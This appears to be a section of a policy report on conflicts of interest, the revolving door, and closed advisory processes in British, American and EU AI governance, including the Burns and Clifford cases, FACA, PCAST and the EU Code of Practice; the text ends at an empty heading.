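Someone who has built a safety filter has a good idea of where such filters fail, and can tell when a company's account of its system leaves something out. Irving had led safety teams at two of the developers AISI tests. In *Why I joined AISI* he argued that coordination was important and short of resources, and urged other technical people to follow him. An institute that hired no one from developers would be formally more independent, but it would have to trust more of what developers told it.

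An institute can also find or train some excellent testers who have never worked for a developer, though it may need experienced people to teach them. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, came from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

Many AISI staff gave up higher pay to work there, so money is unlikely to have been their motive. The pay they gave up is weaker evidence about their later plans. Some described the work as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they saw it as temporary. A researcher who expects to return to a developer in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even though she has given up two years of high pay.

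### The rules in 2026

Britain relies mostly on codes and on each department's judgement, while the United States has made several of its main rules criminal law.

| Situation | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An official owns shares | She declares them, and the department may require sale or recusal | She commits a crime if she takes a substantial part in a matter that affects her own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies |
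| Her former employer has business before her | The department decides what she may work on | She normally stays out of specific matters involving that employer for one year, or two after an exceptional leaving payment |
| She is discussing a new job | She reports any approach that could create a conflict | She steps back from matters affecting the possible employer |
| She leaves | Senior officials need approval for new jobs for two years, and junior ones in some cases for one; conditions can include a waiting period or a lobbying ban | She may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter she worked on; senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year |
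| She knows secrets | Her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves | Serving officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority; duties about classified information last for life |

The American rules for staff who leave government have a large gap, because they mainly restrict contact with the government on someone else's behalf. A tester could generally leave CAISI, immediately join a developer and help it behind the scenes to prepare for CAISI's next test, as long as she kept CAISI's secrets. President Biden required political appointees to sign a stricter ethics pledge, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

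Britain abolished its advisory committee on business appointments in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now advises on the most senior officials, while the Prime Minister's independent adviser on standards handles former ministers and departments handle almost everyone else. Shortly before it closed, the committee cleared Sunak's job at Anthropic on condition that he did not lobby the government until July 2026, two years after he left office.

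Matt Clifford's move in 2026 was a harder test of the British system. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds much research involving AI. He had already been through the usual process as a government adviser. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024), a public register, records that he sold his shares in the AI company Faculty. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to work for Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later wrote to Parliament that the department had assessed the conflict and agreed in August that Clifford could stay. He would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and keep ARIA's information from it.

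The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the government that the dual role created "a clear conflict of interest". Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) that Clifford decided on 6 September to resign so that his Anthropic job would not distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026) noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards had lasted five days in public. Clifford stayed until 6 November for the handover, under stricter terms that barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight.

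Officials followed their code, and there is no sign that Anthropic gained anything. But the arrangement, which officials had considered acceptable for a month, ended within a week of outsiders learning about it. No one could have used the Freedom of Information Act to request the terms from ARIA, which the Act does not cover.

Recusal also leaves a person's contacts intact. An openDemocracy article complained that British start-ups would now compete with a man who had the phone number of every politician who mattered. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by about 24% when that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

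### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. At OpenAI he had studied how weak supervisors might control models more capable than themselves before moving to Anthropic. He reportedly gave up Anthropic equity to take the post.

At the time, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*. Burns was out of the role within days of his selection.

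Accounts differ on what happened to Burns and whether he had become director. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign, and that the White House removed him once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while he was still completing the steps to start work. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, though a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary.

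The removal could be defended as protecting CAISI's independence. Burns had come almost directly from a company whose models CAISI had to test. Selling his shares would not have ended his friendships there, and the normal one-year recusal would have kept the director away from one of the most important developers while the government was in open dispute with it. A cautious ethics lawyer might have advised against appointing him at all.

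But no official is known to have given that reason in public. American rules provide for recusal in such cases, and a deputy could have handled Anthropic for a year. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, yet the Post's account, as relayed, mentions only Anthropic. He had worked at Anthropic more recently, which explains some of the difference. The administration also tolerated closer ties elsewhere. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's AI adviser in a part-time role that let him keep working in the private sector. He then moved to the President's science advisory council, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because Sacks didn't run model tests, but he influenced policy for the whole industry.

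The evidence therefore suggests that the White House was more likely punishing a tie to a company it disliked than applying a general rule about independence. This conclusion relies on one newspaper's account of the White House's thinking. It would be much weaker if there were a written ethics opinion from April, or if a candidate with similar ties to a company the White House liked had been rejected.

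The distinction affects recruitment. Under a published conflict rule, a researcher at Google DeepMind can work out before she resigns what she must sell and which work she must avoid. After the Burns case, she also has to guess whether her former employer will still be in favour with the White House when she arrives. Some good candidates will presumably stay where they are, and those who move may be more careful about annoying the White House.

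### What studies of other regulators found

Economists have two main theories about officials who later join industry. One is that these officials go easy on companies to please future employers. The other is that they are stricter, because a tough record shows employers their skill and makes their knowledge of the rules more valuable.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both theories at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses the agency recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private law firms had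 been tougher, though there was some sign of leniency among those based in Washington.

By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them. Examiners approved these firms' applications roughly ten percentage points more often, based on comparisons with their decisions on other applications and with their colleagues' decisions. They were also lenient towards other firms that could plausibly have hired them. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality.

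David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of public CVs to study banking supervisors, and their findings are closer to the SEC result. More supervisors left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. That makes sense if strict rules make people who understand them worth hiring, but it is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency. The study tracked flows of staff, not individual decisions, so it could have missed favours.

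The SEC's lawyers worked on public cases, where prospective employers could see how good they were. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that hardly anyone checks. An AI tester's job has elements of both. Breaking a model's safeguards is the kind of work that impresses developers, so hope of a job with one may well make testers try harder to find flaws. Softening a sentence in a draft, or agreeing that a repair needs another month, is more like the examiner's unchecked decisions. If the findings apply to AI, bias is more likely to appear in how and when an institute reports a flaw than in whether its staff find it. A researcher would need the drafts, the dates and the testers' later jobs to check this.

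## Advisory panels and closed drafting groups

An executive at an AI developer can take part in government decisions by sitting on an advisory panel for a few days a year, while keeping her job and her shares. The panel only advises, but officials often build policy from the options it gives them. It may already have discarded the alternatives by the time the public sees a proposal.

### How a panel shapes policy

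The choice of members strongly influences what a panel recommends. If a minister asks six developers and six companies that buy AI how to make the technology safe, they may well recommend sensible tests, but even if they all act in good faith, they probably won't suggest that some of the buyers do without AI.

Whoever writes the panel's question can narrow the advice further. The question "How should hospitals use AI safely?" assumes that they should use it, and a panel usually can't examine that assumption unless it can choose its own topics.

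Members then discuss drafts, mostly in private, and an objection can disappear without any public record. If ten of twelve members agree, the panel can publish the two dissents with names and reasons, mention only that "some members" had doubts, or adopt a compromise vague enough for all twelve to sign. Readers may mistake that vagueness for scientific agreement, and they never get to consider the dissenters' reasons, right or wrong.

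Finally, officials decide whether to publish the advice and whether to answer it. Even a written answer that rejects the advice is useful, because the government has to give a reason that others can challenge.

### What American law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, partly because its members feared industries were using advisory committees to gain private influence over agencies. The Act applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice and at least one member of the group is not a federal official.

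The sponsoring agency must file a charter for the committee and choose members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and submit statements, keep minutes, and make the committee's papers available, subject to the usual exemptions for secrets. Officials can close all or part of a meeting, for example to discuss classified material, but must justify this in writing. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing.

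Much of this is routine. The Department of Energy's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2022) announced a meeting that was only partly closed, and the department's *Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2026) announced one that was open to the public.

The balance rule is harder to enforce than the rules about notice. In 1989 three federal appeals judges heard a complaint that a food-safety committee had no consumer representatives, and each wrote a separate opinion. One thought courts could not judge balance at all, one thought the committee was balanced enough, and one would have ruled against the government. The Act does not require committees to publish minority reports, but their minutes must describe the discussion accurately.

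Officials can lawfully get advice without these duties. They can meet companies one at a time, or bring them together and ask for individual opinions, since the Act covers only the advice of a group. They can also fill a task force entirely with officials and let it consult anyone. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged this practice after Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force met industry executives in 2001. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto, so an executive could attend every meeting and contribute much of the discussion without bringing the group under the Act.

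Subcommittees are another gap, because they can usually meet in private if they report to a parent committee that debates their work rather than just approving it. For example, the Office of Science Advisory Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 17 July gave 90 minutes to updates from a subcommittee on the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to science. One of the two presenters worked for Google DeepMind. The public had half an hour for comments at the end of the day, under a "10-minute rule", which presumably left room for about three speakers. They could respond to what the subcommittee presented but probably not to options it had dropped earlier.

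### Four bodies compared

Many technology companies train some models, so the table counts people as developers only if they come from companies that train leading general-purpose models. The American figures come from the lists the two administrations announced.

| | Homeland Security board, 2024 | President's science council, 2026 | EU scientific panel | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
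| Who chose the members? | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The President | The European Commission | The Commission chose the chairs; other participants applied |
| Who set the question? | The Secretary, under a presidential order | For the AI risk report, a White House task force | The AI Act, though the panel can raise an alert itself | The AI Act |
| Members from developers | 4 of 22 (18%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | None, by rule | None of 13 chairs and vice-chairs; developers took part in the consultation |
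| Access to meetings | Exempt from FACA | Public, unless officials justify closing them | Members owe a duty of confidentiality | About 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for developers |
| What outsiders can read | Members' names and a final framework | Minutes and reports | Members' declarations of interests | Three drafts and the final text |
| Must the government answer? | No | Yes, to Congress, within a year of a public report | No; the Commission may act on an alert | Not to each comment |

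### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Under the department's founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the Secretary appointed the members, chaired the meetings and could dismiss anyone at will. He also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". A 2002 law lets the Secretary exempt the department's advisory committees.

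The department appointed every member as a representative, which in American law means someone who speaks for an organisation or interest. Experts whom the government appoints for their own judgement usually become special government employees and are subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest, which did not apply to this board. Representative status was realistic in one way, since nobody would have expected the head of OpenAI to be neutral about OpenAI. But it left the public without the financial disclosures and recusals normally required of experts appointed for their own judgement.

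The board had 22 members, according to the full list published by Federal News Network. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet came from leading developers. Four more came from Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, which also trained models, bringing the total to eight, or 36%. In all, thirteen members ran large companies, including an airline and an oil producer. The other nine were five people from civil rights groups, other non-profits and think tanks, a Stanford scientist, a governor, a mayor and a White House official. SecurityWeek noted that Meta and X had no seat.

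So critics of the industry were on the board, though in a minority. According to the announcement, reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the board would advise "the broader public" as well as the Secretary. In November 2024 the department published a framework, written with the board's help, that recommended voluntary steps for developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. Outsiders could criticise the framework, but because the meetings had been closed, they couldn't tell what the civil rights members had asked for and failed to get.

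The board lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, the acting secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). A letter released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) acknowledged that presidents may choose their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss them with no replacements ready. The department abolished the AI board on 7 March and published its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (Department of Homeland Security, 2025) six days later. Because the chief executives lost their seats too, the dismissals were an exercise of political control over the panel and hardly a victory for the developers on it.

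### The President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is subject to FACA. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 members named in March 2026, with David Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. Two of the 13, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, came from leading developers.

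By that count, the council has a slightly smaller share of developers than the Homeland Security board had, but the count leaves out members with other commercial stakes in AI. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and the chiefs of Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle were selling the chips, servers and computing power that developers need. Adding them and Oracle's former chief executive Safra Catz to the developers brings the number of members with an obvious commercial stake in AI's growth to eight of 13 (62%). A similar count for the Homeland Security board gives ten of 22 (45%).

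The council also has far fewer people from outside business. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted one university researcher among the members, and *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) described almost all of them as current or former chief executives of major technology companies. No member represents a civil rights or consumer group. Trump's order setting up the council required "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The White House could argue that it met these terms because the members cover several technologies, including nuclear fusion and quantum computing, but it would be harder to argue that the council is balanced on AI risk.

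That question came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen's firm. This doesn't show that he influenced the choice of adviser, but a reader of the report would want to know about the connection.

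The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At its first meeting, it decided to ask PCAST for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, "model control and accountability" and other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also promised to consult consumer and civil liberties groups. Consulting them could offset some of PCAST's imbalance, but they would comment from outside while executives helped write the advice.

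The task force has 120 days to write its own report on AI risks and the federal government's responsibility for them, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. PCAST's advice would therefore have to arrive by about the end of January 2027 to be of much use. But the administration postponed the council's 6 November meeting, and the White House did not immediately explain why, according to CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel*. The Energy Department's website listed 13 November as the new date, but the department then withdrew it, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews.

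The public knew about the postponement because officials had announced the meeting in advance. The task force itself appears to consist only of officials, so FACA does not require it to announce its meetings. It met on 12 November, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* relied on a statement from a spokesperson. An unnamed official gave more detail to Bloomberg, whose story the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk relayed. The task force had recommended that agencies limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. In October it had warned developers that they must report and fix such incidents or face unspecified consequences.

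The change may be wise, since a company that fears a penalty has a reason to hide a breach. It could also leave victims with less protection, depending on which kinds of liability the agencies limit. Those victims would have had some chance to comment under FACA if PCAST had discussed the same proposal.

### The EU's independent panel

By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or models. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Its members may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. In 2025, the Commission sought 60 experts to serve renewable two-year terms.

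The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with systemic risk. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model. The Homeland Security board could advise the Secretary, but no law connected its advice to such powers.

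An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it. If the Commission ignored an alert, outsiders might never learn that the panel had sent one. Confidentiality may be necessary while officials check an accusation that could cut a company's value by billions, but there is less reason for it once they have decided what to do.

Strict independence may also make a panel slower to notice a danger, because none of its members work for a developer. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission demand information from a developer at the panel's reasoned request, so experts can learn from developers without giving them a vote. The independence rule is less effective against looser ties. A professor can be formally independent while her former students work at a developer or while she hopes for access to its next model, and her declaration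 of interests may not mention either fact.

### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act sets general duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how they can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law. The Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, mostly academics and policy researchers, and none of them worked for a leading developer. They began work in September 2024 with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups, published three drafts, and finished in July 2025.

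Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this openness was misleading. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and crowded online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions. The groups believed developers used this privileged access to weaken the code.

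When the Commission set up the process, it explained that it would hold the workshops because providers were the code's main addressees and the chairs needed to hear from them in each round of drafting. It also promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants, who could comment on every draft. The Act gives this position some support, because it allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The unequal roles therefore came partly from a law that elected politicians had passed in public.

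The Commission's reason justifies asking companies whether a proposed test is technically possible. It is a weaker reason to give them extra time to argue about which risks the code should cover, because privacy or patients' groups may know as much about those risks as developers. Minutes help, but other participants could respond to the companies' arguments only after the chairs had heard them.

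The chairs published their drafts, so critics could at least follow the changes. The third draft, for example, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every provider had to assess to those for providers to consider. That fits the claim that developers weakened the code, although the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. Private access evidently didn't get every company what it wanted, since Meta, a developer eligible for the workshops, refused to sign the final text and complained that it went far beyond the AI Act.

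### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord created no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

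Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers in the text. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord doesn't set a common test method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, and the published accounts mention no duty to make an auditor's findings public.

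On an ordinary reading of FACA, a president who asks companies for a promise is not asking a committee for advice, so the rules for advisory panels did not apply to the accord. Nobody had to balance the group's membership, announce the drafting sessions or keep minutes. Microsoft's Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and others attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They may have objected to something, or the White House may not have asked them to sign. If the group had been a FACA committee, its minutes would probably have shown which.

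The accord became public, unlike the administration's testing framework. Anyone can read its single page and ask why a company should choose its own auditor, but outsiders could not ask this before the deal was done. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that might later become laws or regulations. If they start to recommend rules to the government as a group, under the government's direction, their meetings will look much more like those of an advisory committee, and a court might have to decide whether FACA applies.

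Officials met the six companies again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees would aim to review compliance by the same date. These dates give outsiders a definite way to check the companies' progress.

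According to the White House account of the meeting, officials and companies also "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Developers whose discoveries had raised the worry were helping to announce that there was little cause for alarm. They may have been right, but independent cryptographers can't test the reasoning from an announcement.

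Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, were also on PCAST's original list. The council's report on AI risks will have to address, at least implicitly, whether voluntary controls are enough, so members who signed the accord would be judging a commitment they made themselves.

### The case for closed doors

Defenders of private meetings argue that people speak more honestly when nobody will quote them. An engineer may admit that a safeguard is failing, and a campaigner may accept a compromise that her supporters would attack. Research on the US Federal Reserve gives this argument some support. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their past meetings existed and would become public after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.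 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but they found that less experienced members came better prepared, and this benefit seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

Central bankers discuss interest rates, so the comparison with AI panels is loose, but it suggests that the need for candour can justify closing a discussion and perhaps withholding members' individual remarks for years. Candour is a weaker reason to hide who the members are. The Federal Reserve committee's members are public figures, and the committee publishes its decisions and names any dissenters soon after each meeting. A company may speak more frankly if nobody knows it is on a panel, but its competitors and critics then can't point out what it stands to gain from its advice.

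The need for speed is a good reason to skip formalities in an emergency. If an AI agent is attacking a hospital network, officials should call the developer without waiting to publish a notice. FACA doesn't prevent such a call, and it allows shorter notice of committee meetings in exceptional circumstances. But a 120-day deadline for a report leaves time to list the authors and publish the question. The need for speed also doesn't justify keeping advice secret after an emergency is over.

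Security is the strongest reason to close a session. A panel can't usefully discuss an unpatched flaw in the electricity grid in public. But officials can close that part of the meeting and leave the rest open, as PCAST's 2022 notice shows. Keeping members' names secret needs a separate justification, such as danger to a particular adviser who does undercover work. The Secretary of Homeland Security considered his board's subject too sensitive for open meetings, yet his department announced the names of all 22 members.

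As with test reports, officials can remove details that would help an attacker and still disclose who gave the advice, what they recommended and whether anyone dissented. The proposal to limit legal liability for 12 months contained no obvious details of that kind, yet the public learned of it only from an official who would not be named.

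## How private agreement can weaken public debate

An adviser who objects in a closed meeting may get a policy changed, but nobody outside the meeting learns what was wrong with it. Critics of close ties between governments and AI developers think the public loses something even when the adviser is right and wins. Their argument has four premises:

1. Few people know enough to criticise AI safety policy in detail.
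2. Access to models and advisory roles give many of these people reasons to object in private.
3. Private objections leave no public reasons for others to use.
4. Policy therefore faces less informed public challenge, even if the policy itself improves.

Private agreement can weaken public debate even when nobody acts in bad faith. A researcher may stay quiet in public because she expects a phone call to the company to fix the problem sooner than an article would. This is therefore a more modest claim than a charge of capture, which requires an industry to have steered policy away from the public interest.

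How much close ties reduce public criticism depends heavily on how many people could speak up. Suppose that 20 people understand a flaw in a testing policy, and each has a 10% chance of criticising it publicly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 15 of them accept advisory roles or access to models, and this cuts each one's chance to 1%, the chance of any public criticism falls to 1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 49%. But if 200 people understand the flaw and 150 of them do the same, the chance stays above 99%. These numbers are invented, and real critics don't act independently, since one person who speaks out often encourages others. Even so, the argument that close ties suppress criticism is much weaker if many people have the relevant expertise.

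### Is expertise scarce?

Some people who work on AI policy worry that too few experts are independent of industry. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues report that an executive at an American advocacy group compared AI to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s. The executive saw few credible leaders on AI policy who had no ties to industry and wouldn't look for a job there after working in government. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. Their story partly undermines the worry, because these people were critics despite their ties.

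The number of published papers suggests that general expertise in AI safety is fairly common. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found more than 2,000 on AI safety in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Many of these papers' authors presumably work for developers or know little about government testing, but even a small fraction of them would be far more than 20 people.

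A study of American public comments gives a better idea of who makes informed arguments to government in public. Before an American agency issues a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten federal agencies. It includes only cases in which the government later responded in some form, such as guidance or a report.

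They started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. After they also removed mass-campaign duplicates and files without usable text, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a check against citations marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type, and at least 80% of what it extracted was correct. They compared types of commenter using regressions that adjusted for comment length.

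Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

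Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry can overwhelm regulators with technical information through public comments alone. They also described civil society groups as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options in front of a decision-maker. That second conclusion is weaker because they didn't record which policies the comments supported, and a campaigner can cite many varied sources in favour of a single option.

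Citations are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. An engineer who describes how her company's filter fails may tell a regulator more than a professor who cites thirty papers. We also don't know whether the citations influenced anyone, since many of the 40 cases had not led to regulation. A company that can brief officials in private has less need to put its best evidence in a public comment, and Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have other advantages, including lobbying and testimony to Congress. The thinly sourced comments from businesses are therefore consistent with the worry about private influence, but they don't confirm it.

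Hundreds of outsiders can evidently criticise AI policy in detail, but far fewer know how an unreleased model behaves, what a developer told its testers, or why officials delayed a report. The premise that informed critics are scarce is therefore convincing for particular models and decisions, but not for policy in general. Researchers could test it by listing the flaws that evaluation bodies found through special access, then checking how many of these flaws outsiders found independently and how much later.

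### Do ties make critics object in private?

The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be failing to address them. Several signed anonymously. OpenAI used to pressure departing staff to agree never to criticise it by putting their equity at stake.

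The evidence is thinner for outside testers and government advisers. They also sign confidentiality agreements and may want to keep their access, which gives them reasons to stay quiet but doesn't show how often they do. The interviews by Wei and colleagues, the most systematic attempt to find out how industry influences American AI policy, mostly concern other channels.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers, working with the research organisation RAND, held the interviews in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked in the United States, three in the EU and one in Britain. The researchers deliberately did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of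 possible channels of influence, asked which ones mattered most in AI policy, and coded the answers. The abstract lists the six most common channels, and the text gives figures for four others.

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems, measures or solutions and away from others | 15 |
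| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Release or withhold information selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or offer favours | 4 |
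| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or rule-making | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Warn officials of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The interviewees also discussed personal networks, public relations, influence over private auditors and standards bodies, and staff who move between industry and government. They disagreed about whether such moves were already a problem.

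Several of these channels can weaken public debate without anyone silencing a critic. One interviewee pointed out that a company can support researchers who already share its views instead of paying others to change theirs. It can invite them onto advisory boards or endow their professorships, and officials then hear from them more often. If a panel of such researchers raises few objections in public, joining it may not have changed what they say.

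The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, and a channel that many people notice may have little effect. Agenda-setting is also a broad category that includes much ordinary persuasion. No expert mentioned private threats, which could mean that companies rarely make them or that outsiders rarely hear about them. The researchers showed interviewees a table that may have prompted some answers. They didn't choose their interviewees at random, and they warn that their results may not apply outside the United States. The interviews also took place before the American institute had signed its first testing agreements, so they contain almost nothing about voluntary access.

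Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulating AI in the public interest, which makes it hard to tell when policy has moved away from that interest. Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that capture has happened.

A better test of whether ties silence experts would compare what each one published about a developer or an evaluation body before and after joining a panel. Researchers could then compare these experts with others whom officials had shortlisted but not appointed. If only the appointed experts became quieter, the role would be the likely cause. Governments have these shortlists but rarely publish them.

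### What a public objection leaves behind

While an objection stays private, it gives outsiders no reasons they can use, almost by definition. It is unclear how often such objections come out later. The public can read the doubts of AISI's directors only because Andy Burnham chose to release their letter, and people still don't know what, if anything, the civil rights members of the Homeland Security board objected to.

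In American rule-making, an objection that fails can still be useful later because the agency has answered it in writing. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited public comments, they had made no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge such comments partly to protect their rules in court. Even so, a judge can ask whether the agency's answer makes sense, and a later official who regrets the rule can go back to the objection. When an adviser loses an argument in a closed meeting, her successors have no such record unless someone publishes the minutes.

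### Does public challenge get weaker?

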